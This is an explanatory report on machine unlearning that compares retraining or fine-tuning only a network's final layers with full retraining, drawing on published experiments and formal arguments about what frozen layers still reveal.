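# Retraining only the final layers as an approximation to full retraining in machine unlearning

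## What retraining the final layers does and what it stands in for

Machine unlearning is the task of removing the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model, so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on them. The obvious method is to delete the examples and train a new model from scratch on the rest, but this is expensive for a large neural network. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate of more than $100 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4. Retraining only the final layers is one of the cheaper substitutes. The developer leaves the earlier layers unchanged and trains the last few again on the remaining data.

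Goel, Prabhu and colleagues defined the two standard forms of the method in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (2022). They offered both as simple baselines for comparison with more sophisticated methods, and wrote that they did not expect them to be "gold-standard unlearning procedures". Researchers have used them as baselines ever since.

### Why anyone removes training data

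Privacy law is the best-known reason for machine unlearning. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) interpret the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's data protection regulation as requiring a company that receives a deletion request to remove the person's data from both its databases and the models it trained on that data. Removing it from the models matters because neural networks memorise details of single training examples as well as learning general patterns, and an outsider can sometimes detect or even extract those details.

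Developers also delete data for reasons unrelated to privacy. They may discover after training that some labels were wrong, that part of the data was systematically biased, or that an attacker planted examples to corrupt the model. Goel and colleagues point out that a small amount of such data can change how a model handles new inputs, so developers want to remove the behavior the model learned from the data as well as anything it memorized.

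These purposes call for different results. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023) treats three of them separately: removing biases, clearing up confusion caused by mislabelled examples, and protecting users' privacy. To remove a bias, the developer wants the model's predictions to disagree with the deleted examples' labels as often as possible, because those labels were the problem. But this would undermine privacy, since an unusually high error on someone's data reveals that the data was deleted.

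### What counts as having unlearned

Unlearning divides the training data into a forget set, the examples to remove, and a retain set, the examples to keep. The original model is trained on both sets. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone, and the goal of unlearning is to match it. The starting weights and the order of the examples are random, so two training runs on the same data produce different networks. "The retrained model" is therefore shorthand for a probability distribution over networks, which is compared with the distribution of networks that unlearning produces.

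Exact unlearning produces a model with the same distribution as the retrained model. Full retraining achieves this by definition, but developers who plan ahead can use methods that need less computation. Hayes and colleagues describe one that splits the training data into separate groups, trains a model on each and combines their predictions. A deletion request then requires retraining only one small model, but each model learns from less data. Approximate unlearning saves computation by not requiring an exact match, and most approximate methods are heuristics supported by experiments, not proofs.

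Certified unlearning sits in between. It is approximate, but with a proved limit on the error. Let U be the model that comes out of the unlearning procedure and R the retrained model. The procedure is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every forget set and every set S of possible models,

Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ

Pr[R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ S] + δ

For any property a model might have, unlearning and retraining must produce models with that property almost equally often. The factor e^ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small extra allowance for cases where that limit fails. If 10% of retrained models would label a deleted photograph correctly with high confidence, then with ε = 0.1, at most 11.05% of unlearned models may do so, plus δ. When ε and δ are both zero, unlearning and retraining produce the same distribution of models, and the unlearning is exact.

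*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) gave this definition for a single deleted example, adapting it from differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect a trained model. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) states it for forget sets of any size. ε limits how reliably someone can tell whether a model came from unlearning or from retraining. If the two are equally likely and δ = 0, the best possible guesser is right at most a fraction e^ε / (1 + e^ε) of the time, which is 52.5% for ε = 0.1 and 73% for ε = 1. At ε = 5 it is 99.3%, which means hardly any protection.

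Guo and colleagues show that it is not enough for unlearned weights to be close to the retrained ones, because they can still reveal that a removed example was in the training data. In their example, a linear model has one weight per training example, and that weight is zero unless the example was in the data. If a removal procedure shrinks the weight to a tiny number, the resulting model is very close to the retrained one, but anyone who sees that the weight is not zero knows the example was there. Their own procedure adds random noise during training to hide such differences.

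Researchers also differ on what may serve as the reference. Guo and colleagues use the original learning algorithm, run without the deleted example. Goel and colleagues accept any training process that uses only the retain set, reasoning that no such process can produce a model with information specific to the forget set. Sarmasarkar and colleagues also allow a separate reference algorithm. Goel and colleagues note that, under the looser definition, an untrained network with random weights has unlearned perfectly. Such a network is useless, so evaluations of unlearning methods must also consider accuracy.

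Certified unlearning is hard to prove for deep networks. According to Sarmasarkar and colleagues, most proofs assume a convex loss (roughly, an error surface with a single valley) or at least a unique best solution, and deep networks have neither. *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) is among the few exceptions. Retraining the final layers, in Goel and colleagues' general form, comes with no value of ε or δ, so it is a heuristic.

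### Head retraining and head fine-tuning

A deep network is a sequence of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. We can split it into two parts, g and h. The earlier layers, g, turn an input x into features, a list of numbers that describe x. The last k layers, h, are called the head and turn the features into a prediction, so the whole network computes h(g(x)). The methods in this report retrain h and freeze g, which means that g keeps its weights from the original model.

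Head retraining is what Goel and colleagues call "exact-unlearning the last k layers", or EU-k. It goes as follows:

1. Take the original model and freeze everything except the last k layers.
2. Reset those k layers to random weights, so that they are as they would be before any training.
3. Train them on the retain set, with the same training procedure that produced the original model. The frozen layers pass features forward and never change.

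Head fine-tuning, or CF-k, leaves out the second step. The last k layers start from their current weights and continue training on the retain set. CF stands for catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned from old examples when training continues without them. This is usually a nuisance, but here it is the intended effect. Because the head starts from a good solution, CF-k needs far fewer passes through the data than EU-k.

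The word "exact" in EU-k refers to the treatment of the last k layers, not to exact unlearning of the whole network. After head retraining, the forget set can still affect the head, but only through the features that the frozen layers supply. After head fine-tuning, it can also affect the head through the starting weights, which came from training on the forget set. In both cases, the frozen layers were trained on the full data, whereas every layer of a fully retrained model is trained on the retain set alone.

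Both procedures need the retain set but not the forget set. A company can therefore erase the deleted records before running the unlearning, which it cannot do with methods that raise the model's error on the examples it should forget. Both procedures can also handle large deletions, because the amount of computation does not grow with the number of examples removed.

EU-k retrains the final k layers of a network. At k = 0 the original model is unchanged, and when k covers every layer, EU-k is full retraining. In between, the same k can cover very different shares of a network. Goel and colleagues tried k = 10 on a 20-layer network, where it is half the layers, and on a 110-layer network, where it is about a tenth.

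Papers also count k in different ways. *Machine unlearning through fine-grained model parameters perturbation* (2024) follows Goel and colleagues in retraining the last 5 or 10 layers. In *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, the methods "freeze the first k layers", and *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses k in the same sense in its own experiment. On a 20-layer network, k = 5 would mean retraining 15 layers under this definition but 5 under Goel and colleagues'. Hayes and colleagues write both that the first k layers are frozen and that the unfrozen layers are the k closest to the output, which can both be true only if exactly half the layers are frozen. *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning* (Qiao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) updates only the final layer.

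A smaller difference concerns how the layers are reset. *Deep Unlearn* (2024), a benchmark of unlearning methods, describes EU-k as restoring the last k layers to "their initialization state", which could mean either the weights they had before the original training or a new random draw. The choice matters little for unlearning, because both sets of weights are random and hold no information about the data.

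### What a training step costs

Goel and colleagues chose the last layers partly because the early ones take the most computation. We can roughly estimate how much freezing the early layers can save. Let F be the computation needed for a forward pass, which runs a batch of examples through the whole network to produce predictions. The backward pass, which computes how to change each weight, takes about 2F. At each layer, it computes one set of gradients for the weights and another to pass to the layer below, and each set takes about as much computation as the forward pass through that layer. An ordinary training step therefore takes about 3F.

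Now suppose that the frozen layers account for 90% of the compute. The forward pass still takes F, because the head takes the frozen layers' features as input. The backward pass can stop at the bottom of the head, so it takes only 2 × 0.1F = 0.2F. Each step therefore takes 1.2F instead of 3F, a 2.5-fold reduction. Shrinking the head further helps little, because every step still includes the full forward pass, which limits the reduction to a factor of three.

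Storing the features removes that floor. The frozen layers always give the same features for the same input, so the developer can compute the features once for the whole retain set and train the head on the stored copies. Each step then takes 0.1F for the forward pass and 0.2F for the backward pass, or 0.3F in total, a tenth of the original compute. The initial pass to compute the features adds F per batch. Over 30 passes through the data, full retraining takes 90F per batch and head retraining on stored features takes F + 30 × 0.3F = 10F, a ninefold reduction.

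Random data augmentation rules out storing features in this simple way. Many training procedures randomly crop or flip each image every time it is used, so features stored from one version don't match the next. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, used random crops and flips while unlearning, so they could not have stored features this way. Hayes and colleagues could have, because they switched augmentation off to match earlier unlearning experiments. Switching it off and halving the training set lowered their models' accuracy to about 73% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes.

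The count covers the arithmetic of one step and assumes the 90% share. Goel and colleagues measured a much smaller drop in running time for head retraining. Head fine-tuning also needs fewer steps.

### Kinds of deletion and ways to check it

Experiments on unlearning mostly use one of two kinds of forget set. Class removal forgets every example of one class, such as all 5,000 training pictures of cats in CIFAR-10, while random removal forgets a sample drawn from all the classes. After class removal, the retrained model has had no cats in its training data and never predicts "cat". After random removal, it still classifies most of the forgotten pictures correctly because it was trained on thousands of similar ones, so an unlearning method that makes the model fail on them has removed too much. Some experiments fall between the two, such as those in which Hayes and colleagues remove 200 random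 examples from a single class.

Membership inference is guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. It works because models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on, so the simplest attack sets a threshold on the model's confidence in the correct answer. Stronger attacks train many models with and without the example and compare how each group responds to it. For unlearning, Hayes and colleagues set the attack up as a game. The attacker receives the unlearned model and, depending on a coin toss, either a forgotten example or one the model never saw, and must say which it is. If unlearned and retrained models have the same distribution, no attacker can beat 50% accuracy. A poor score by one attacker is only limited evidence that the distributions match, since a better attacker may exist.

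Attacks of this kind usually use only the model's outputs, whereas a linear probe tests its internal features. The researcher freezes the layers that produce the features, trains a new linear classifier on those features, and checks what it can predict. If it can identify the forgotten class, the features still hold that information, regardless of what the model's own head predicts. Jeon and colleagues ran a test on this principle, replacing the heads of unlearned models with randomly initialized ones and training the new heads on 2% of the original training data, including the forgotten class.

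Retraining only the final layer (k = 1) is almost the same as linear probing, since both train a new linear classifier on frozen features, but the training data differ. After class removal, the retain set has no examples of the deleted class, so the new head never learns to predict it, even if the features separate it cleanly from every other class. Training a probe with a few labelled examples of the deleted class can show whether they do.

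## The case for it: late layers hold what is specific to the data

Goel and colleagues based their case for retraining only the last layers on the different roles of early and late layers in image classifiers. The early layers respond to general features such as edges, colours and textures, which appear in nearly every photograph. The later layers combine these into patterns that separate the classes of a particular dataset. An edge detector trained on 50,000 pictures would probably come out much the same if a few hundred of them had been missing. The layers that distinguish cats from dogs depend far more on which cats and dogs were in the training set. If the forget set mostly affected the late layers, unlearning should focus on those. Freezing the early layers then avoids the part of training that takes the most compute, where there is least to correct.

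Goel and colleagues also argue that an unlearning method must be able to learn. If someone swapped the labels on half the examples of each class in a two-class task, a large network could memorise all the labels and score close to 100% on its training data. It would do little better than chance on new examples, because the labels were in effect random. A model retrained without the mislabelled half has only correct labels to learn from and should classify new examples well. To match it, an unlearning method has to give the original model an ability it never had. Methods that use only the forget set can only erase, but head retraining and head fine-tuning train on the retain set, so they can add this ability, at least as far as the frozen features allow.

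Because their cost does not grow with the number of deletions, both also cope with large ones better than the methods that split the training data into groups and train a separate model on each. Suppose there are P groups and n deleted examples fall into them at random. Any one group escapes with probability (1 − 1/P)^n, so the expected number of models to retrain is

P · (1 − (1 − 1/P)^n)

With 20 groups, 10 deletions affect 8 models on average. A hundred deletions affect 19.9, so nearly all of them must be retrained. Deletions this large are not unusual. A company may drop all records older than a set age, many people may request deletion at once after a privacy scandal, and in face recognition one person's photographs can make up a whole class.

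Head retraining also requires no preparation during the original training, unlike the splitting methods or the certified procedure of Guo and colleagues. It works on a network trained in the ordinary way years ago, provided the retain set still exists. The developer chooses k, the number of final layers to retrain. A larger k removes more of the deleted data's influence but takes longer. In Goel and colleagues' tests on a 110-layer network, k made almost no difference to accuracy. After they deleted one class of CIFAR-10, the error on the other nine was 8.4% with one layer retrained, 8.6% with ten and 8.8% with fifty, against 8.2% for full retraining.

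### Deleting one class from a small dataset

Goel and colleagues compared their two methods with four earlier ones on Small-CIFAR-5, a five-class subset of CIFAR-10 with 200 training images per class, according to Hsu and colleagues, who also use it. Goel and colleagues chose this subset because two of the earlier methods needed too much memory for the full CIFAR-10. They used each method to make ResNet-20, a 20-layer network, forget every example of one class. They measured forgetting by "targeted error", the share of that class's images that the model still assigns to it. This shows whether the model remembers its training images when measured on the forget set, and whether it still recognises the class in new images when measured on test images. The seconds are each method's running time.

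| Model | Targeted error, forget set | Targeted error, test images | Test error, all five classes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% | 97.3% | 16.3% | – |
| Amnesiac | 22.3% | 21.6% | 74.3% | 1.7 |
| LCODEC | 20.7% | 20.2% | 80.3% | 226.9 |
| CF-1 | 18.3% | 12.3% | 30.9% | 4.4 |
| EU-1 | 9.6% | 4.3% | 31.9% | 9.4 |
| CF-10 | 15.6% | 9.3% | 29.4% | 5.2 |
| EU-10 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 32.6% | 10.8 |
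| Retrained | 0.0% | 0.0% | 32.5% | 12.3 |

The test images include the deleted class, and a model that never predicts that class gets all of those images wrong. These errors account for 20 points of the retrained model's 32.5% test error. A lower test error can therefore mean that the model has not fully forgotten the class, as with CF-10. EU-10 has a test error within a fraction of a point of the retrained model's and recognises only 2% of the forget set.

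EU-1 still classifies 9.6% of the forget set correctly, although its new layer was never trained on an example of the deleted class. This is probably because the output for that class starts from random weights, and training on the retain set lowers it only for features found in the remaining images. Some deleted images may differ enough from those images that the deleted class still gets the highest score.

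Amnesiac unlearning records the weight changes from each batch of training examples, then subtracts the changes from every batch that contained a deleted example. Deleting a whole class meant subtracting the changes from all the batches. LCODEC selects a subset of the weights to adjust and removes examples one at a time, and its errors accumulate. Both methods ended close to random guessing, which on five classes would give a targeted error of 20% and a test error of 80%.

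The other two methods, Fisher and NTK-Fisher, are missing from the table because they started from a different original model. Both gave near-random results on Goel and colleagues' network, so the comparison used the training procedure of the methods' designers. Fisher adds random noise to the weights, with more noise where the retain set depends on them less. It left a targeted error of 94.6% on the forget set, against 92.3% before unlearning, so it forgot nothing. NTK-Fisher treats the network as approximately linear and computes the change in weights in one step. Its test error was 31.0%, compared with 41.4% for retraining, and it also reduced targeted error far less than EU-1 or CF-1. Each method took about 142 seconds, while retraining that model from scratch took 9.8 seconds.

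EU-k and CF-k clearly outperformed the four earlier methods, but those methods were weak baselines. Three were slower than the full retraining they were meant to replace, and the fourth ruined the model. Full retraining is a stronger baseline, and EU-k and CF-k have a much smaller advantage over it.

### Why the saving in time was small

EU-1 took 9.4 seconds and full retraining took 12.3, so training one layer instead of twenty saved less than a quarter of the time. One reason is that Goel and colleagues ran head retraining for as many passes through the data as the original training. Head fine-tuning ran for half as many passes and took about half as long.

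The forward pass also limits the savings, because freezing layers reduces computation only in the backward pass. Even so, by the rough count of arithmetic given earlier, freezing should have cut the time by nearly two-thirds, to about 4 seconds. The other 5 seconds probably went on fixed overhead, such as loading images and starting many small operations on the graphics card. This overhead is noticeable because a small network on a small dataset does so little arithmetic.

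Larger experiments saved somewhat more time. *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks* reports that retraining the last three layers of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 took 821 seconds, against 1,021 for full retraining, a saving of about a fifth. For an 18-layer network on TinyImageNet, a larger collection of small photographs, the times were 2,318 and 3,846 seconds, a saving of about two-fifths. The training used random crops and flips, so storing the features was not an option.

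A developer can save much more computation by training for fewer passes through the data. Hsu and colleagues trained EU-k for 10 passes, compared with 137 for their full retraining. After class removal on CIFAR-10, the EU-k model had a test accuracy of 92.2%, against 93.9% for the retrained model. That loss of accuracy is reasonable for about a fourteenth of the passes, but most of the saving comes from stopping early, and freezing layers adds little.

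### Deleting a class and deleting single examples

The Small-CIFAR-5 result is for class removal and does not carry over to other deletions. *Learn to Unlearn* tested both class removal and random removal with a membership inference attack trained to tell the outputs of original models from those of retrained ones. The score is the area under the attack's ROC curve, where 0.5 means guessing. The random-removal experiment deleted 100 images from each class of CIFAR-10 and used a five-layer network. The score was 0.659 both before unlearning and after retraining the last layer. It fell to 0.559 with two layers retrained and to 0.504 only with all five. The class-removal experiment deleted five classes of TinyImageNet from the 18-layer network, and retraining the last layer alone lowered the score from 0.705 to 0.535. *Learn to Unlearn* concludes that retraining the last few layers can be a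 good approach for removing classes but does not work for removing individual data points.

That comparison changes the network and dataset as well as the type of deletion, and the attack was run only once. Hsu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, using the same 18-layer network and the same CIFAR-10 class throughout and deleting either half of the class (2,000 images) or all of it (4,000). For both EU-k and CF-k, they trained the final layer and the last two residual blocks, which are groups of convolutional layers. The "gap" in the table is the average distance from the retrained model, in percentage points, over four measures: accuracy on the retain set, error on the forget set, test accuracy and the failure rate of a membership attack.

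| Model | Half the class: error on forget set | Half the class: gap | Whole class: error on forget set | Whole class: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 8.3 | 0.0% | 48.2 |
| CF-k | 0.0% | 8.2 | 0.1% | 40.6 |
| EU-k | 1.1% | 7.7 | 100.0% | 0.8 |
| Retrained | 9.5% | 0 | 100.0% | 0 |

When the whole class was removed, EU-k came closer to the retrained model than any other method tested, but when only half was removed, it was barely better than leaving the original model unchanged. EU-k also came closest for class removal on Small-CIFAR-5, though its test accuracy was 84.5%, against 93.3% for the retrained model. The reset layers were trained on only 800 images.

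Hsu and colleagues explain the difference by comparing class removal to transfer learning, in which a developer fits a new head to a network trained for a related task. Going from ten classes to nine changes the task, and a new head on the old features handles that change well. When half of a class's images are removed, the task stays the same, and the new head relearns the class from the remaining images.

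*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) explains the class-removal half more exactly. It starts from neural collapse, a pattern that appears when training continues until the training error is close to zero. The features of each class's training images cluster around their mean, and the means of the K classes are as far apart as possible. If we measure the means from their common centre and scale them to length 1, the inner product of any two is −1/(K − 1). The final layer's weights for each class point in the same direction as that class's mean.

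With ten classes, a training picture of a cat therefore scores 1 for "cat" and −1/9 for every other class. To stop the model from answering "cat", it is enough to change the head so that the "cat" score falls below the others, and the features can stay the same. Gao and colleagues prove that a common unlearning objective, which raises the error on the forget set, does this when the class means stay fixed. It makes the "cat" weights point away from the cat mean, so the model no longer labels any training picture of a cat as "cat".

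The same geometry suggests why a new head cannot do much for random removal. The head's output depends only on the features, so if a forgotten cat has the same features as the cats in the retain set, any head must give it the same answer with the same confidence. A fully retrained model never fitted that picture, so the cat's features would lie further from the cat mean, as they do for any new photograph, and the model would sometimes get it wrong. In Hsu and colleagues' experiment, the fully retrained model was wrong 9.5% of the time and EU-k 1.1%. Real features do not collapse completely, which leaves the head some room to treat forgotten images differently, but EU-k's low error suggests that there isn't much. The head can change which answers the model may give, as class removal requires, but random removal has to change the features of particular images, and those are set by the frozen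 layers.

Head fine-tuning is less predictable than head retraining, even on whole classes. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned only the final layer of an 18-layer network on the retain set, which is CF-1 under another name. The network then recognised none of the deleted CIFAR-10 class, but still recognised 47.7% of it when every layer was fine-tuned. CF-1 left 18.3% of the forget set recognised in Goel and colleagues' experiment, and CF-k left 99.9% in Hsu and colleagues'. The training settings probably explain much of this spread. Fine-tuning moves the weights little when the error on the retain set is small, and Hsu and colleagues' original model already classified the whole retain set correctly. A short run at a low learning rate may then hardly move the head, a problem that resetting the head avoids.

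### How researchers use the two methods now

Goel and colleagues' comparison is now of mostly historical interest, since the methods they beat date from 2020 to 2022. Later work still uses the argument about early and late layers, though not always to support retraining only the final layers. *Machine unlearning through fine-grained model parameters perturbation* repeats the argument, then reports that retraining or fine-tuning the last 5 or 10 layers left much higher accuracy on randomly chosen deleted data than other methods did. Its own method selects the most sensitive weights anywhere in the network. The high accuracy is limited evidence of poor unlearning, because a fully retrained model also classifies most randomly deleted images correctly. Hsu and colleagues' figures are stronger evidence because they measure the distance from a retrained model.

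Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use EU-k and CF-k, but as baselines for testing other ideas. Hsu and colleagues include them among eleven existing methods in a study of whether unlearned models still recognise slightly altered copies of deleted images.

Qiao and colleagues use unlearning algorithms to make models fairer or harder to fool, not to protect privacy. They test two versions of nine algorithms, one that deletes harmful examples and one that gives every example its own weight, and find that the weighted versions do better. They say they are not trying to rank the algorithms. Their experiments also can't show the effect of freezing layers, because every algorithm updates only the final layer of their neural networks. Their other model, logistic regression, has just one layer, so EU-1 is the same as full retraining.

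Gao and colleagues use final-layer training as a diagnostic. For most of the methods they tried, updating only the final layer gave about the same accuracy on deleted and retained classes as updating the whole network. They take this as a warning that a method can pass these tests without changing the features.

Goel and colleagues, who proposed EU-k and CF-k, called them "simple analytical tools". By raising k, they could produce a series of models from the original to the fully retrained one, each with less of the forget set's influence than the last, and check whether a given test of unlearning could tell them apart. Class removal was a poor test. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, resetting one layer of a 110-layer network was enough to match the scores of full retraining, so the test could not detect anything that the other 109 layers still held. Goel and colleagues considered class removal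 too easy and designed a harder test, the interclass confusion test, to replace it. The best published figures for their own method, on Small-CIFAR-5, come from class removal.

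## The case against it: the frozen layers carry over what they learned

When Goel and colleagues retrained one layer of a 110-layer network, the other 109 kept the weights they had learned from the full data, including the forget set. This limits what anyone can prove about head retraining and head fine-tuning. The limit is exact for head retraining, which leaves the gap between the frozen layers and their fully retrained counterparts unchanged.

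### What head retraining can guarantee

Let S be the full training set and R the retain set. (R stood for the retrained model in the definition of certified unlearning.) Let E(S) be the frozen layers' weights after training on S, and E(R) the weights the same layers would have after training on R. Both are random variables because training is random.

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. At 0 the distributions are identical, and at 1 some event always happens under one and never under the other. If a model is equally likely to have come from either distribution, someone guessing which one it came from is right at most (1 + TV)/2 of the time, or 70% when TV is 0.4. TV is also the smallest δ that works in certified unlearning when ε = 0.

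For the reference, take a model trained on R, reset its head and train the head again on R. The forget set plays no part in this, so Goel and colleagues' definition allows it. So does the definition by Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, which lets the developer alter a model trained on the retain set in any way that doesn't depend on the forget set. The unlearned model and the reference now differ only in whether E(S) or E(R) lies under the new head, and

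TV(unlearned model, reference) = TV(E(S), E(R))

The left side cannot be larger than the right. For any property a whole model might have, let p(e) be the probability that training a new head on frozen weights e gives a model with that property. The same p applies to the unlearned model and the reference, because training the head uses only e, R and fresh random numbers. The probability that the unlearned model has the property is the average of p over E(S), and for the reference it is the average of p over E(R). Since p lies between 0 and 1, these averages differ by at most TV(E(S), E(R)). Guo and colleagues average over feature extractors in the same way in one of their proofs.

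It also cannot be smaller, because the frozen weights are part of the model. Anyone who can tell E(S) from E(R) can ignore the head and make the same guess. Golatkar and colleagues prove the general rule for another measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They show that applying a function to the weights cannot increase the divergence.

The same two steps work for any ε and δ. Head retraining is (ε, δ)-certified against this reference exactly when E(S) and E(R) satisfy the two inequalities, so any protection was there before the developer retrained the head. If the reference is instead an ordinary retrained model, whose layers were all trained together, the second step still holds and the gap is at least as large.

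The equality doesn't determine how large the gap is. If the early layers are as general as Goel and colleagues argue, deleting data may barely change their weights. But a small change can still give a large TV. Suppose one frozen weight follows a bell curve across training runs, and deleting the data shifts the curve's centre. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation gives a TV of 0.04, and a shift of one standard deviation gives 0.38. If the weight doesn't vary at all between runs, any shift gives a TV of 1. Golatkar and colleagues add noise to the weights for this reason, but head retraining adds none to the frozen layers.

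Even a certificate that the head is close to its retrained weights doesn't show that the whole model has forgotten the deleted data. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) certifies a head that sits on frozen features from Meta's language model Llama-3.2-3B and is updated after each deletion. The head is a ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), so its retrained weights are the exact solution of a system of linear equations. Rounding errors build up over the updates, and the certificate bounds how far the head's weights have drifted from that solution. In one test, the bound was tight enough to approve all 21 states. But the certificate doesn't cover the frozen features, and Zhao and colleagues write that closeness to the exact solution "does not establish semantic forgetting".

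### A deleted record that stays readable

A small example shows how bad the worst case is. Suppose a hospital trains a model to score notes as urgent (1) or routine (0). The input has one number for each word in the vocabulary, which is 1 if the note contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. The first layer combines these into a single feature, z = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …, and the head multiplies z by a weight b to give the score. All the a's start at 0 and b starts at 1. Training makes one pass through the notes, and after each note it changes the weight aⱼ by

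−0.1 · (score − label) · b · xⱼ

One patient's surname, word j, appears only in that patient's note. The note comes first in training, and its label is "urgent". All the a's are still 0, so the score is 0 and aⱼ changes by −0.1 · (0 − 1) · 1 · 1 = 0.1. Every other note has xⱼ = 0, so aⱼ never changes again. Without this patient's note, aⱼ would have stayed at 0.

The patient now asks the hospital to delete the note, and the hospital uses head retraining. It freezes the a's, resets b and trains b on the remaining notes. The weight aⱼ is frozen, so it stays at 0.1, and it has no effect on the training of b because none of the remaining notes contains the surname. Anyone who opens the model file can see that the hospital once had a note containing that surname, and can tell from the plus sign that the note was urgent. The event "aⱼ is not zero" has probability 1 for the unlearned model and 0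 for the reference, so the TV is 1, the same as before retraining.

This is Guo and colleagues' example of the telltale weight, moved into a layer that head retraining doesn't change. In an image network, nearly every picture changes nearly every weight, so the trace of one picture is spread over millions of weights and is much harder to read. Text models are closer to the hospital's case because they store a row of weights for each word in the vocabulary, and during training a row changes mainly when its word occurs.

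### When an outsider sees only the outputs

Most people who use a company's model send inputs and read outputs but never see the weights. Outputs are computed from the weights, so they cannot reveal more than the weights do, but they may reveal much less. For these users, TV(E(S), E(R)) is only an upper limit on what the outputs can reveal.

In the hospital's model, aⱼ affects only notes with the surname. An outsider could send the same note with and without the name and see the score change by 0.1 · b, whereas the reference would give the same score both times. An outsider who didn't try that name would not see this difference. If the model returned only "urgent" or "routine", the difference might be too small to change the answer.

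Golatkar and colleagues found in a follow-up, *Forgetting Outside the Box* (2020), that an attacker can learn much more from a deep network by querying it with images from the forget set than with unrelated ones.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) proves that outputs can match perfectly even when the features differ. If a retrained model's head is a single linear layer with 512 input features and 10 outputs, the features can move in at least 502 independent directions without changing any output. Shifting the features of every forget-set image along one of these directions leaves the model's outputs unchanged on all the training data, but a different linear readout of the features would still show the shift. The proof establishes only that this can happen, and Yong and colleagues call it modest. They consider output tests useful for models that outsiders can only query, but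 too weak to be the only evidence that the forget set's influence is gone.

The objection is therefore weaker against a company that serves its model only through an interface than against one that publishes the weights, but only while the weights stay private. Golatkar and colleagues defined forgetting for attackers who have the weights because nobody knew how much an attacker could recover from the outputs alone.

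### Why head fine-tuning guarantees less

Head fine-tuning starts from the old head, which was also trained on the forget set, so the function p depends on the whole original model, not just its frozen layers. If the reference is a retrained model whose head is also fine-tuned on R, the TV is still at least the gap in the frozen layers, but it can be as large as the gap between the whole original model and the whole retrained model. Where the TV falls between these bounds depends on how much fine-tuning removes the effect of the head's starting weights.

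Sometimes fine-tuning erases nothing. For example, suppose a linear head has two weights and is trained on two examples. The retained example has features (1, 0) and target 2, and the deleted one has features (0, 1) and target 3. The original weights are (2, 3), which fit both examples. Fine-tuning on the retained example starts with zero error, so the weights don't change and the head still predicts 3 for the deleted example. Head retraining would start from random weights, say (0.4, −0.1), and end at (2, −0.1). The second weight keeps its random starting value, so it contains no information about the deleted example.

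*Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) proves this for linear regression with more weights than examples. Fine-tuning changes the weights only in directions spanned by the retained data and leaves them unchanged in all other directions. The loss on the forget set therefore stays at zero, while a retrained model's generally does not. The result holds whether or not the deleted and retained examples share features. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (2025) starts from the same difficulty, that when many different models fit the retain set perfectly, a perfect fit does not show which one retraining would produce.

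Real heads differ from this model in two ways that make their starting weights matter less. Classifiers usually train with a loss that never quite reaches zero, so training keeps moving the weights. Many training procedures also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. With weight decay and a convex loss, a one-layer head has a single best solution, as in Guo and colleagues' linear models. Training for long enough then leads to the same weights from any start, so fine-tuning the head gives the same result as retraining it.

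Weight decay can take a very long time to remove the old head's trace. In Goel and colleagues' CIFAR-10 settings, head fine-tuning makes about 30 passes over 36,000 images in batches of 64, or roughly 17,000 steps. With their weight decay of 0.00005, learning rate of at most 0.01 and momentum of 0.9, I estimate that a weight receiving no gradient from the retained data would shrink by only about 8% in total, so most of the trace would remain. Yet in their tests, head fine-tuning usually forgot nearly as much as head retraining, so gradients from the retained data must have caused most of the forgetting.

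Heads with several layers have no single best solution, and the starting point can affect the result however long the training runs. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) analyses unlearning that starts near a local optimum of the original model. The unlearning fails if the updates stay near that optimum, as they may.

Golatkar and colleagues point out that catastrophic forgetting does not meet their definition of forgetting, because a network can lose its accuracy on an old task while information about that task's data is still accessible from the weights.

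### Other routes from the forget set

The derivation assumes that the forget set can influence the final model only through the frozen weights. In practice, it can also influence the model in other ways, most of which are easy to overlook.

Batch normalisation rescales each feature by its mean and variance, and stores running averages of both for use after training. In a common setup, each new batch counts for a tenth of the updated average, so a deleted image in the last batch of 64 would account for about 0.16% of a stored mean. When a layer's weights are frozen, these averages either keep their old values or update as the retain set passes through, depending on how the developer runs the layer. Goel and colleagues do not specify which in their definition. Updating the averages takes little compute, since the old values count for less than 0.01% after 100 batches of retained data. The new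 averages still depend on the frozen weights, but E(S) already includes that influence.

Head retraining also reuses the original learning rate and schedule. If a developer chose them by comparing results on the full data, they depend slightly on the forget set. They cannot carry much information about it, since a choice among 16 combinations, for example, carries at most four bits. Full retraining with the old settings has the same flaw.

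The number of retrained layers, k, can also depend on the deleted data, for example if a developer tries several values and keeps the smallest one at which a membership attack on the forget set fails. This search also requires keeping the deleted records until it is over, which gives up one of the method's advantages. Choosing k beforehand, on examples that nobody has asked to delete, avoids both problems.

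### Whether similar behaviour is enough

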